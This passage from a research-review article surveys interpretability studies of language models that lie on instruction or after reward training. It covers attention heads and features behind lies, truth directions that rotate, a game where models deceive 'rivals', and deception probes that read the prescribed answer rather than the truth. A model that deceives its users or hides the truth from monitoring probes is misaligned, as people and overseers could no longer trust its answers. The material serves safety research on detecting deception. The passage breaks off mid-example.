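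To test whether the lie depends on the template tokens, the researchers set the outputs of various components to zero at those tokens and averaged the results over 200 examples. Removing MLP outputs in layers 1 to 15, five layers at a time, greatly reduced lying, most of all around layer 2, and the model began to tell the truth. Removing attention showed that the template tokens receive information from the subject of the question ("Australia") at around layer 10 and from words such as "lie" or "deceive" at around layers 11 and 12. The last token then receives the result from the template tokens at around layer 13. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows a similar pattern in somewhat later layers.

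This model, then, uses the template tokens to combine the topic with the instruction. Huan and colleagues also conclude that this use is specific to lying, because the same interventions had little effect when the prompt asked for the truth. That comparison is too weak to support the conclusion, because telling the truth about Australia only requires recalling a fact, while lying requires combining a question with a further instruction. Naming Australia's second-largest city or giving the capital's name backwards would also require combining the two. If the template tokens mattered just as much for those tasks, the model would be using them for unusual instructions in general.

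### Twelve heads, and how to tell a lie from a mistake

Huan and colleagues next removed attention heads one at a time in layers 13 and 15, and only a few had much effect on lying. They then used a greedy search to look for the best combination among all 1,024 heads. They first found the head whose removal reduced lying the most, then the head that reduced it most when removed along with the first, and so on. Removing 12 heads reduced lying to the model's *hallucination* rate, which is how often it gives wrong answers without being told to.

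They define the two rates in almost the same way:

*P*(hallucination) = 1 − *P*(truth)

*P*(lying) = 1 − *P*(truth | instruction to lie)

Here *P*(truth) is the probability that the model gives a correct answer. The lying and hallucination rates both count wrong answers and differ only in the prompt. This definition separates lies from mistakes only if the model knows the answers, so for the head search the researchers chose questions on which it hallucinated less than 10% of the time and lied more than 90% of the time. Removing heads could break the model and make it produce nonsense, but nonsense counts as a wrong answer, so the lying rate falls only if correct answers become more likely.

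The experiments on template tokens used a different measure, in which a language model gave each reply 9 points for a convincing lie, 6 for a poor one, 3 for gibberish and 0 for the truth. The score also falls when a damaged model produces gibberish instead of lies, so it matters that the researchers separately confirmed that removing the MLP outputs brought back true answers.

Removing heads also affected longer replies. When asked for made-up answers about Jeff Bezos, the intact model described him as a line cook from New Orleans known for jambalaya. With 20 heads removed, it described him as the founder of Amazon.

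Huan and colleagues also looked for a difference in activations between lies and honest mistakes. When they projected the activations onto the two directions of greatest variance, honest mistakes lay closer to correct answers than lies did. But all the lies came from prompts telling the model to lie, while the mistakes and correct answers came from prompts asking for the truth. The gap may therefore show only that the activations encode the instruction.

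Finally, they steered the model along a direction computed from 200 pairs of honest and lying prompts. Under a prompt to lie, this raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from 61.3% to 59.7%. They steered only in middle layers, where the activations moved part of the way from those for lies towards those for true answers. The activations kept moving in the same direction in later layers, without further steering. In both Llama 3.1 and Llama 2, the later layers seem to finish producing whichever answer the middle layers began.

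### When the prompt contains the wrong answer

A model can also give false answers without being told to lie, by imitating false examples in its prompt. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave 11 models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative, and then asked them to label a new example. In some prompts, they swapped the labels consistently, so that every positive review was labelled "negative". GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 such examples than with correctly labelled ones.

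Using the logit lens, Halawi and colleagues found that accuracy in the early layers was similar after correct and false examples. The two cases separated at what they call a critical layer, which was between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J for all but two of the datasets. After that layer, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with false ones. With false examples, an answer read from a middle layer was therefore more accurate than the model's final answer.

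Removing all the layers after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy with false examples from 37.4% to 47.7%. Removing only the attention heads in those layers raised it to 47.6%, while removing only the MLP layers raised it only to 38.0%. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, however, removing the late heads lowered accuracy slightly, from 45.2% to 44.4%.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect in GPT-J to *false induction heads*. If a prompt labels "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport" and then asks about "beet", a false induction head attends to the labels of the other vegetables and makes "sport" more likely. The researchers selected the five heads that did this most strongly on a toy dataset. On average, these heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while random heads showed almost no difference. Removing the five heads closed 38.9% of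 the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones across 14 other datasets, with little loss of accuracy when the examples were correct.

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, found a related pattern in newer Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to infer a rule from examples, one of which followed a different rule. This one example often misled the models even when as many as seven others were correct. Probes detected both rules in the early and middle layers, but a preference between them formed only in the late layers, where some attention heads reduced support for the correct rule. The conflict here is between examples, since the models could not answer the questions without them.

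Both results fit source competition, with late heads shifting the output towards a wrong answer that appears in the prompt. They explain less about instructed lying. In the Australian example, "Melbourne" does not appear in the prompt, so a copying head can't copy it and the network has to retrieve it from the facts it has learned.

### Tracing lies feature by feature

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow a model's whole computation on a single prompt. The method uses *transcoders*, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate the model's MLP layers. The entries in a transcoder's dictionary are called features. An *attribution graph* then shows which features influenced which others on the way to the output.

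*Attribution Graph Analysis of Instructed Deception in Large Language Models*, a poster by Azmain, a student at the College of Wooster, studies instructed lying in Qwen3-4B. It compares prompts that differ only in whether they ask the model to answer "correctly" or "incorrectly". Ten features in layers 8 to 14 appeared in all seven attribution graphs for lying and in none of the honest ones. Turning off any one of them did not restore the true answer. Three had labels related to correctness, and suppressing these made the lie stronger. Only reversing all ten at once, at twice their normal strength, made the model answer truthfully. Azmain concludes that support for the truth competes with suppression of it, rather than the model first evaluating the answer and then inverting it.

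The idea is worth testing more widely, since the evidence comes from only seven graphs and the questions concerned invented facts, which the model cannot have learned in training. The "correctness" features were active only when the prompt contained the word "incorrectly", so some of them may just detect that word. As with steering in general, the strong steering that restored the true answer may not work through the model's usual mechanism.

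Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, traced features in the same model, but asked it to keep a code word secret rather than to state a falsehood. They selected 112 features by hand, starting from words such as "hidden" and "confidential". Suppressing the ten most common features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had kept it secret. Amplifying them made the model conceal the word in only 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, and reveal the word in half of the cases where it had kept it secret. If the features simply switched concealment on and off, amplifying them should not have caused those disclosures.

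### Do a few heads make a lying mechanism?

In both Llama models, changing about 1% of the attention heads is enough to stop most lies under the conditions tested. These heads may not be dedicated to lying, since changing a few heads is also enough to alter how a model performs many ordinary tasks.

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) studied instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They recorded each attention head's average output while a model followed an instruction, inserted that average into a run with an uninformative prompt, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. They then summed the average outputs of the 20 most effective heads into a single vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream made models perform the task without any instruction, raising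 accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best cases. The same vector works for Egypt and for Chile, so it represents the task rather than a particular answer.

The lying heads could work in the same way, carrying the instruction "give a false answer" to later layers, which then choose "Sydney" using whatever mechanism they would use to name any Australian city. Removing the heads would then stop the lie because the instruction would not reach those layers. Neither zeroing the heads nor replacing their activations with those from an honest run can rule this out, since both remove the instruction along with anything else the heads compute. A better test would copy the heads' activations from a lie about Australia into an honest run about France. The model should name a wrong French city if the heads carry only the instruction, and should become more likely to answer "Sydney" if they carry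 the false answer itself.

Heads that a search selects together may do different jobs, as with the heads that suppress a forbidden word. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides the heads involved in learning from examples into writers, which support the answer, and cancellers, which suppress it. Davidson and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, only four of the top 20 heads for tasks given as instructions were also among the top 20 for the same tasks given as examples. So a model that lies on request and a model that imitates false examples may well rely on mostly different heads.

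Removing a mechanism used only for lying should also leave true answers unchanged. The forum post *Uncovering Unfaithful CoT in Deceptive Models* reports that in a model fine-tuned to deceive, removing the three most important "deceptive heads" lowered the probability of lying by 28.6% and the probability of telling the truth by 33.9%. Campbell and colleagues found that erasing information about truth from layers 19 to 23 harmed performance more than erasing it from most other layers, which suggests that these layers handle truth more generally. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports that the heads most active in instructed lying also overlap with those active when a model agrees with a user's mistake.

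A mechanism used only to produce false answers might still have nothing to do with misleading anyone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) compares such cases to a person reading out a misleading script. The listener may be deceived, but whoever wrote the script came up with the strategy. To show that deception itself plays a role, an experiment would have to establish that the model favours a falsehood because of its effect on the listener. The studies of instructed lying don't test this. The closest evidence comes from comparing two instructions to Llama 2 that differ in one word. Patching the 46 heads restored most honest answers about science when the model was told to answer "in a deceptive manner", but fewer than half when it was told to answer "in an inaccurate manner". Deceiving and being wrong on request may depend on partly different components, or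 the heads may just respond more strongly to words like those in the prompt that Campbell and colleagues used to find them.

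## What happens to the truth direction while a model lies

When Campbell and colleagues told Llama 2 to lie, truth probes trained on honest prompts began to label true statements false partway through the network. That could happen if the truth direction rotates gradually from layer to layer, if it flips at one point, or if something else replaces it. Later studies have compared the direction at every layer, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B.

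### Measuring the angle

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, asked this model whether statements such as "Antananarivo is a name of a country" were true or false. They ran the statements under two kinds of system prompt, the message that sets an assistant's general behaviour. One kind left the model honest and the other told it to lie. At each layer *l*, and separately for each condition, they subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones:

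*d*⁽ˡ⁾ = mean(*h*⁽ˡ⁾ for true statements) − mean(*h*⁽ˡ⁾ for false statements)

"True" and "false" refer to the facts here, whatever the model answers. Each layer therefore has an honest direction and a lying direction, which the researchers compared by cosine similarity:

*c*⁽ˡ⁾ = (*d*_honest · *d*_lying) / (‖*d*_honest‖ ‖*d*_lying‖)

Perpendicular directions score 0 and opposite ones −1.

In the earliest layers, activations from the honest and lying conditions largely overlap. True and false statements then form separate clusters, and the truth directions for the two conditions are roughly parallel. From about layer 9 of 32, the lying direction rotates away from the honest one, becoming perpendicular and, by the later layers, nearly opposite. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms its representation to comply with the instruction. This is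 a version of the changed truth representation account.

### Four tasks compared

The researchers repeated the measurement with 156 differently worded instructions to lie, and also tested Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B. They added three other tasks:

- In the sycophancy task, 100 system prompts told the model to agree with the user, who always stated a wrong opinion.
- In the spatial task, Alice and Bob sit facing each other with a plant on Alice's left, and the model says which side the plant is on from Alice's point of view or from Bob's. The direction here separates left from right.
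- Hallucination served as the control, because nothing in the prompt asks for a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, then compared questions the model got right at least eight times with questions it got wrong at least eight times.

They summarised the rotation under each prompt as the largest fall in cosine similarity from any layer in the first half of the network to any layer in the second half:

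*r* = max(*c*⁽ⁱ⁾ − *c*⁽ʲ⁾), with *i* in the first half and *j* in the second

To find out how large a fall could arise by chance, they shuffled the true and false labels 10,000 times and measured the fall after each shuffle. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Task | System prompts | Average fall in cosine similarity | Shuffles with a fall at least as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.447 | under 0.01% |
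| Spatial perspective | 20 | 1.402 | under 0.01% |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.162 | 63.2% |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.881 | 0.03% |

Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so an average fall of 1.447 means it dropped to −0.447 or lower on average. The lying direction therefore reverses, though "nearly opposite" describes some prompts better than others.

The sycophancy result is much weaker than its average suggests, because most random divisions of the statements produced a fall at least as large. The prompts also confound truth with wording. The user is always wrong, so every true statement comes with the user's opinion that it is false, and the direction separates the two wordings as well as true statements from false ones.

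Cosine similarity also falls when the model hallucinates, by less than when it lies but by more than chance would explain, which makes hallucination an awkward control. Yang and colleagues give cosine similarity less weight for hallucination because true and false statements separate less clearly, and their activations form curves instead of two clusters along a line. The two conditions in the hallucination comparison also contain different questions, whereas the lying task uses the same statements in both.

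The truth direction rotated less when the model failed to lie. The average fall was 1.030 for the six prompts that did not produce lies, compared with 1.448 for those that did. Some of the rotation may therefore come from the instruction itself, regardless of the model's answer, but six prompts are too few to estimate how much. OLMo, which was less reliable at following the instruction to lie, also had a noisier pattern.

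### Following single answers

Yang and colleagues tracked individual runs, because a direction calculated from averages cannot show what happens on a single prompt. They followed each run along three directions: from false to true statements, from lying to honest instructions, and from failed to successful lies. For the statement "A group of lions is called a pride", the paths of an honest answer, a successful lie and a failed lie start close together and separate at around layer 9. The failed lie stays near the successful lie along the lying-to-honest direction, but near the honest answer along the failed-to-successful direction.

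A simple classifier trained on these paths identified which of the three cases a run belonged to with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. It scored 77% on system prompts it had not seen, so the paths contain more than the wording of particular prompts, although the drop suggests that wording helps. These figures don't measure how well the method would catch an unexpected lie. Honest runs and lies always came from different instructions, so recognising the instruction was part of the task. The paths also extend into late layers, where the model has largely settled on its answer.

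The role-play experiments come closer to testing unexpected lies, because the prompts give the model a goal but no instruction to lie. In one, the model plays a Volkswagen salesman told to do whatever he can to make the sale, and a customer asks whether the company's rigged emissions test was an accident. On role-play prompts from the MASK benchmark, the directions again rotated apart. Classifiers trained on role-play were 82% accurate on role-play and 76% accurate on instructed lying, while those trained on instructed lying were 68% accurate on role-play. Lies told for a goal and lies told on request seem to be processed in partly similar ways, at least in this model.

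### The heads behind the rotation

To find out which components produce the lie, Yang and colleagues ran the honest prompt and replaced the activations of individual attention heads with their averages from lying runs. They used 20 lying prompts with up to 100 examples each. Only a handful of heads changed the answer much, and those with the largest effects were mostly in layers 13 to 15. Huan and colleagues used a different method, removing heads instead of replacing their activations, and had also found important heads in layers 13 and 15 of the same model.

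The researchers then patched the top heads together, from one up to 30, and tracked two effects. One was the change in the logit difference between the correct and the incorrect answer. The other was the share of the lying run's rotation that appeared in the patched honest run:

normalised rotation = *r*_patched / *r*_lying

A value of 0 means patching caused no rotation, and a value of 1 means it caused as much rotation as the instruction to lie. Patching more heads increased both effects, while patching the same number of random heads did almost nothing.

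Yang and colleagues write that their results do not directly show that rotation affects behaviour, only that the two seem to have a common cause. If the heads only carry the instruction to later layers, some components there might rotate the truth direction while others determine the answer. Patching the heads would then change both, even if the rotation had no effect on the answer. An experiment could test this by reversing the rotation during a lying run without patching the heads. If the rotation causes the lie, the model should then answer truthfully.

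The directions begin to separate at about layer 9, several layers before the most important heads, so something earlier must start the rotation even if these heads cause most of it.

### A general operation, or a choice between two answers

The truth direction rotated almost as far in the spatial task as in lying, even though describing where the plant is from Bob's point of view involves no deception. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that rotation is a general way of transforming a representation before answering. A monitor that flags rotation as deception could raise a false alarm whenever a model takes another person's perspective.

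The operation could also be simpler than a change of perspective. Both tasks have only two possible answers, and the experimental condition always calls for the other one. Since Bob sits opposite Alice, the model only has to swap "left" and "right". *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models given visual tasks did well when the two viewpoints were the same or 180° apart but failed at angles in between, which suggests that they were mirroring the scene rather than mentally rotating it. Better tests would seat Bob at the side of the table or ask an open question about Australia's capital, because "Canberra" has no single opposite.

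Llama 2 lied on request but mostly did not follow Campbell and colleagues' instruction to swap "True" and "False", which a universal rule for swapping answers would not easily explain. Llama 3.1 may work differently, or the network may transform answers in similar ways without using a single mechanism.

Activations can also rotate away from each other when the prompt doesn't ask the model to transform anything. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) added either a correct or an incorrect word to 300 queries about finance, medicine and transport, then measured how far and in which direction each word moved the activations. In six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the two movements were about equally large on average, but their cosine similarity fell from 1.00 to between 0.65 and 0.80 in the middle layers. This rotation is much smaller than the one in lying. It may also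 have little to do with truth, since any two words might produce it. Marín notes that the experiment still needs a control with random words. In the two models where patching gave interpretable results, no single layer or group of neighbouring layers consistently restored the correct word.

### How much truth directions vary without a lie

Interpreting the rotation requires knowing how much a truth direction moves when a model is not lying. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured this in four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B. At every layer, the researchers trained a probe on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they would classify "The city of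 Paris is not in France" as true. These probes may have detected only that Paris and France are associated. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statements.

This weakens the conclusion that the model first represents the truth and then transforms it. When the lying direction starts to turn at about layer 9, the network may not yet represent truth in a form that takes "not" into account. The honest and lying directions could be parallel before that point only because both conditions contain the same statements. The two studies used different prompts, so their layer numbers are only roughly comparable.

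The layer at which truth becomes readable also depends on the task. It was much later for arithmetic statements such as "37 + 15 = 52" and for statements that required counting cities in a list than for simple facts. A layer where truth is readable during one kind of lie could therefore be too early for another.

Even a harmless instruction can greatly change the truth direction. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one found for the statement alone. Differently worded requests to judge a statement gave closely aligned directions. Replacing the question with the meaningless "Green table running bright." also moved the direction, though less. A fall in cosine similarity from 1 to 0 therefore does not by itself show that a model is lying. A fall well below 0 is harder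 to explain by a harmless change in the prompt, especially since Yang and colleagues asked the same question in both conditions. Comparing two differently worded honest prompts in their setup would show how much of the fall is due to wording.

The result also depends on how researchers define the direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared truth directions with and without an accompanying document. For each statement, they took the difference between the model's activations when told to support it and when told to refute it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions with and without a document started out nearly perpendicular, began to converge around layer 9 and were closest near layer 15. Over the same layers, the honest and lying directions in Yang and colleagues' experiment moved apart.

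Cosine similarity can itself mislead, because it gives every dimension the same weight, including the many along which activations barely vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a version that corrects for this. With *a* and *b* as the two probe directions and Σ as the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how they vary, it is:

cos_Σ(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √((*a*ᵀΣ*a*)(*b*ᵀΣ*b*))

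In Llama-3.3-70B, the ordinary cosine accounted for 56% of the variation in how well probes trained on one dataset worked on another, and the corrected version accounted for 98%. The problem probably affects *Testing the Limits* more than the rotation study. *Testing the Limits* uses trained probes, whose weights can contain a lot of noise in dimensions where activations hardly vary, while the rotation study uses differences between average activations, which lie mostly in dimensions where activations do vary. *Testing the Limits* doesn't rely on angles alone, though. It also found that probes trained on bare statements were less accurate, at least in some layers, on prompts with the added question.

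### Features that switch on and off

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* also studied Llama-3.1-8B, along with Gemma-2-9B, but came to a different conclusion. The models judged statements under a truthful, a neutral or a deceptive prompt. On simple affirmative statements, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% under the neutral prompt to 10% under the deceptive one, and Gemma's fell from 98% to 16%. Other models complied less with the deceptive prompt. Llama-3.1-70B was still right 60% of the time and Mistral-7B 92%. The internal analysis therefore covers two models that lied more consistently than the others.

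The researchers trained probes to predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False". Accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma under all three prompts. They took this as a sign that the factual information survives and that later layers only change which word the model selects, which is the late override account. But they trained separate probes for each type of prompt, and a new probe can learn a reversed direction as easily as the original one. High accuracy under all three prompts is therefore equally compatible with rotation. Distinguishing the two explanations requires training a probe on honest prompts and testing it on lies, as Campbell and colleagues did in Llama 2.

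The study also used sparse autoencoders to compare average feature activations under each prompt. In Llama, the truthful and deceptive averages diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. The truthful and neutral averages stayed close throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, so adding an instruction about honesty has little effect by itself. The truthful and deceptive averages also diverged on more varied claims, where a two-dimensional plot of the activations no longer separated true from false. These averages mix true and false statements, so they show that the deceptive prompt changes the model's activations, but not that it rotates the truth direction.

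At layer 16, one of the features that differed most between truthful and deceptive prompts is active almost only under truthful ones, while at layer 32 another is active mainly under deceptive ones. The researchers say these features "flip sign", although their values don't change from positive to negative. They suggest that middle-layer features suppress the truth and late-layer features strengthen the false answer, but the features might just respond to words such as "dishonest" in the prompt. The study includes no causal tests, so it is unknown whether switching the features off would stop the model from lying.

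Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that truth readings can also reverse over a conversation without any instruction to lie. The truth direction may only appear to turn, because the signal for the answer the model is told to give grows while the truth stays encoded as before. Jayabahu (2026) examines this ambiguity in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

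## A game that separates the true answer from the required answer

When a model has to answer "True" or "False", the true answer and the required answer are the same under an honest prompt and opposite under a lying prompt. Researchers who train a probe on honest prompts and test it on lies may therefore believe the probe detects the true answer when it detects the required one. Jayabahu built a small game to separate the two.

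The system prompt contains a secret bit (0 or 1), for example as the value of an "access flag". A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. In the main version of the game, the model answers with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1. With this code and a flag of 1, the model should answer K to an ally and L to a rival. Changing the code makes it harder for a probe to succeed just by detecting the letter the model is about to write.

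Some models played the game because a system prompt instructed them to deceive rivals. Others learned it through reinforcement learning, earning points for true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. Jayabahu tested Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and mostly read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt.

### One probe with two possible meanings

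Suppose a researcher trains a probe on ally trials only and labels each trial with its true bit. Labelling the trials with the prescribed answer instead would give the same labels, and therefore the same probe, because the prescribed answer to an ally is the truth. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two labels *perfect aliasing*. Testing the probe on new ally trials can't show whether it reads the true bit or the prescribed answer, since the two agree there as well.

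On rival trials, the labels are opposites. Let *s*₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial whose bit is 1, and *s*₀ its score on one whose bit is 0. As a detector of the truth, the probe has

AUROC(truth) = P(*s*₁ > *s*₀) + ½P(*s*₁ = *s*₀)

The prescribed answer is 0 when the bit is 1, and 1 when the bit is 0. Scoring the same probe as a detector of the prescribed answer therefore swaps the two groups:

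AUROC(prescribed answer) = P(*s*₀ > *s*₁) + ½P(*s*₁ = *s*₀)

Exactly one of *s*₁ > *s*₀, *s*₀ > *s*₁ and *s*₁ = *s*₀ must hold, so the two AUROCs sum to exactly 1. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for truth therefore has an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer. This follows from the labels, regardless of what happens inside the network, and Jayabahu used it only to check that the code worked.

Even when the probe scores near 0, the true answer can be recovered by reversing the probe's ranking, which would give a score near 1. It is unclear whether the activations contain the true bit separately or only an answer from which one could work it out.

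### Training on both roles

Adding rival trials to the training data separates the true bit from the required answer, because a probe trained to predict the true bit must now do so even when the required answer is the opposite. Jayabahu trained such a probe on trials from both roles and compared it with the ally-only probe on the same held-out rival trials. The table gives AUROCs for the true bit at the final layer.

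| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-only probe | Probe trained on both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded, average of three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, gives all rivals the same answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
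| Mistral-7B, rewarded, gives all rivals the same answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the rewarded Gemma model, which deceived rivals on every trial, the ally-only probe ranked the trials almost perfectly backwards. It worked in earlier layers but began to fail at around layer 24 of 42. The probe trained on both roles ranked the trials perfectly from layer 4 onward.

The second probe had more training data as well as a mix of roles. It trained on about 700 trials, against about 350 for the ally-only probe. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. A shortage of data seems unlikely to explain the ally-only probe's score of 0.006, though, since it would more naturally produce rankings close to chance. The second probe also needs rival trials with known answers, which someone monitoring a model that has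 never been caught lying would not have.

In the four rewarded models for which Jayabahu compared the two probes, the cosine between their directions at the final layer was between 0.53 and 0.59. The second probe therefore isn't the first one reversed, which would give a cosine of −1. It also couldn't have relied only on the prescribed answer and the user's role, because the truth equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of answer and role reproduces that pattern. It must have used some other information about the true bit.

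The last two rows show why an overall rate of deception can mislead. Each model gave rivals the same bit every time, and it looks partly deceptive only because that bit was false about half the time. The ally-only probes did not reverse for these models. A probe that tracked the prescribed answer would have scored near 0, because that answer was still the opposite of the truth. These models may never have computed the prescribed answer for rivals, in which case the ally-only probe could detect little except the truth.

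### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare several prompts or models often train a new probe for each. Jayabahu tested this practice on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 differently worded instructions telling the model to deceive rivals and a simpler game in which the model answers with the bit itself. A *refitted* probe is trained on ally trials from the same instruction it will be tested on. A *frozen* probe is trained once, here on ally trials from one reference instruction, and used unchanged for the other 14.

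The refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, and the frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. The largest gap came from an instruction to lie to rivals on every request, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. They were also applied to the same activations from the same rival trials, so the gap comes entirely from the difference between the probes. More than one direction fit the ally trials, and the two training sets produced different ones.

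Refitting the probes can therefore make the network appear to have changed. Two of the instructions produced lying rates of 80.3% and 80.5%, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 under one and 0.080 under the other. Across the 12 pairs of instructions with similar lying rates, the refitted probes' scores differed by a median of 0.335. The frozen probes' scores, available for ten of these pairs, differed by a median of 0.025.

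The activations also changed with the instruction. From layer 16 onward, each wording moved them further from the reference on rival trials than on ally trials. A frozen probe can show whether such a change affects a given direction, and a refitted probe can recover information that has moved elsewhere. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both probes.

### Deception by training and by instruction

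Jayabahu's results at first seemed to show that rewarding a model for deception during training makes it hide the truth in a different way than instructing it to deceive. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-only probe scored 0.000 on the rewarded model and 0.985 to 0.998 on the instructed one. Copying the residual stream at a middle layer from an ally trial into a rival trial changed the rewarded model's answer at least 99% of the time, but the instructed model's only 51 to 61% of the time.

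But the instructed model played worse, lying to rivals in only 73.5% of trials and telling allies the truth in 90.2%. To make a fair comparison, Jayabahu found eight pairs in which the rewarded and instructed versions both deceived every rival and told every ally the truth. The pairs came from Gemma-2-9B and two Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The ally-only probe scored 0.000 on both versions in every pair. Patching also had nearly the same effect on both versions in the two models where Jayabahu tested it.

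The one remaining difference was that, three tokens before the answer, the probe was less reversed in the rewarded models, by 0.12 on average. If training had taught them to hide the truth, one would expect it to be more reversed. Jayabahu describes these results as a failure to reproduce the original difference, because scores already at 0 can't show a further difference. There was also no matched pair for Llama, the model in which the difference first appeared.

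How often a model lies doesn't predict the probe's score well either. During reward training, the probe still scored 1.000 on Llama's final layer when the model was lying to rivals on 53% of trials. In all three training runs, the score didn't begin to fall until the model was lying on at least 93.8% of trials. Jayabahu cites two earlier studies in which deception probes scored about 0.37, but does not claim that aliasing explains their results.

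### What the second probe reads

A probe score of 1.000 on this game shows less than the same score would for a fact such as Australia's capital. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy carried forward to the last token. The game tests whether the bit stays readable while the model gives the opposite answer, not what the model learned in training.

To reduce the problem, Jayabahu wrote prompts in which the model has to work out the bit. In one, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. In an instructed version of Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. At layers 8 and 16, where the bit was still unreadable, other probes could read which queue was longer and whether the rule used "fewer" or "more". This is good evidence that the layer-24 probe wasn't picking up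 an answer stated in the prompt. However, the model deceived rivals on only 54.5% of these trials and answered allies correctly on 73.3%, and three attempts to train models to play this version with rewards failed. There is therefore no equivalent here of the result from the stated-bit game, in which a model always deceives rivals and a probe trained only on ally trials scores almost 0.

This version also shows that frozen probes can transfer poorly. In the rewarded Gemma model, a probe trained on the stated-bit game with both roles scored as low as 0.282 when Jayabahu applied it unchanged to the new version. A probe trained on the new version reached 1.000.

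Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, had found a similar pattern with arithmetic and facts that the prompt does not state. They trained models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. Bob's answers sometimes match Alice's. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so both Alice and Bob reject "12 + 5 = 40".

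Mallen and colleagues also note that a probe trained on Alice's answers could be detecting either the correct answer or the model's output. In Bob's contexts, such probes usually still matched the correct answer in middle layers but sometimes matched the output in later layers. At the final layer, probes trained with true labels scored 0.862 in Bob's contexts and 0.867 in Alice's. Extra training had taught the models to make Bob's mistakes, so the result may not carry over to a model that lies because of an instruction. It does show that the correct answer can remain readable inside a network that outputs a different one, even when the prompt doesn't supply the correct answer.

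These results don't show that the model uses the bit, so Jayabahu tested this by adding the second probe's direction to the residual stream of the Gemma model that always deceived rivals. Even when the added vector was 1.35 times as large as a typical activation, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

In the instructed Gemma model, steering at layer 32 had more effect. When the true bit was 1, steering along the second probe's direction at different strengths produced truthful answers to rivals in 37 to 52% of trials. Steering along the ally-only direction, which predicted the truth less well, produced them in 16 to 93%. When the bit was 0, steering along the second direction never produced a truthful answer. Steering may therefore have made the model more or less likely to say "1" without changing any record of the truth that it used.

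When Jayabahu ablated the second probe's direction, the model's behaviour stayed the same. But a newly trained probe could still read the bit perfectly from what was left, so the unchanged behaviour is weak evidence about whether the model uses the information.

### How a fixed truth signal can look like a rotation

The same overlap between truth and answer affects the rotation that Yang and colleagues measured. The following example was constructed for this reference and does not come from any of the studies. Suppose the activation at some layer is

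*h* = *t***a** + *y***b**

Here *t* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *y* is +1 if the model answers "True" and −1 if it answers "False". The vector **a** represents whether the statement is true, and **b**, which is perpendicular to **a**, represents the model's answer.

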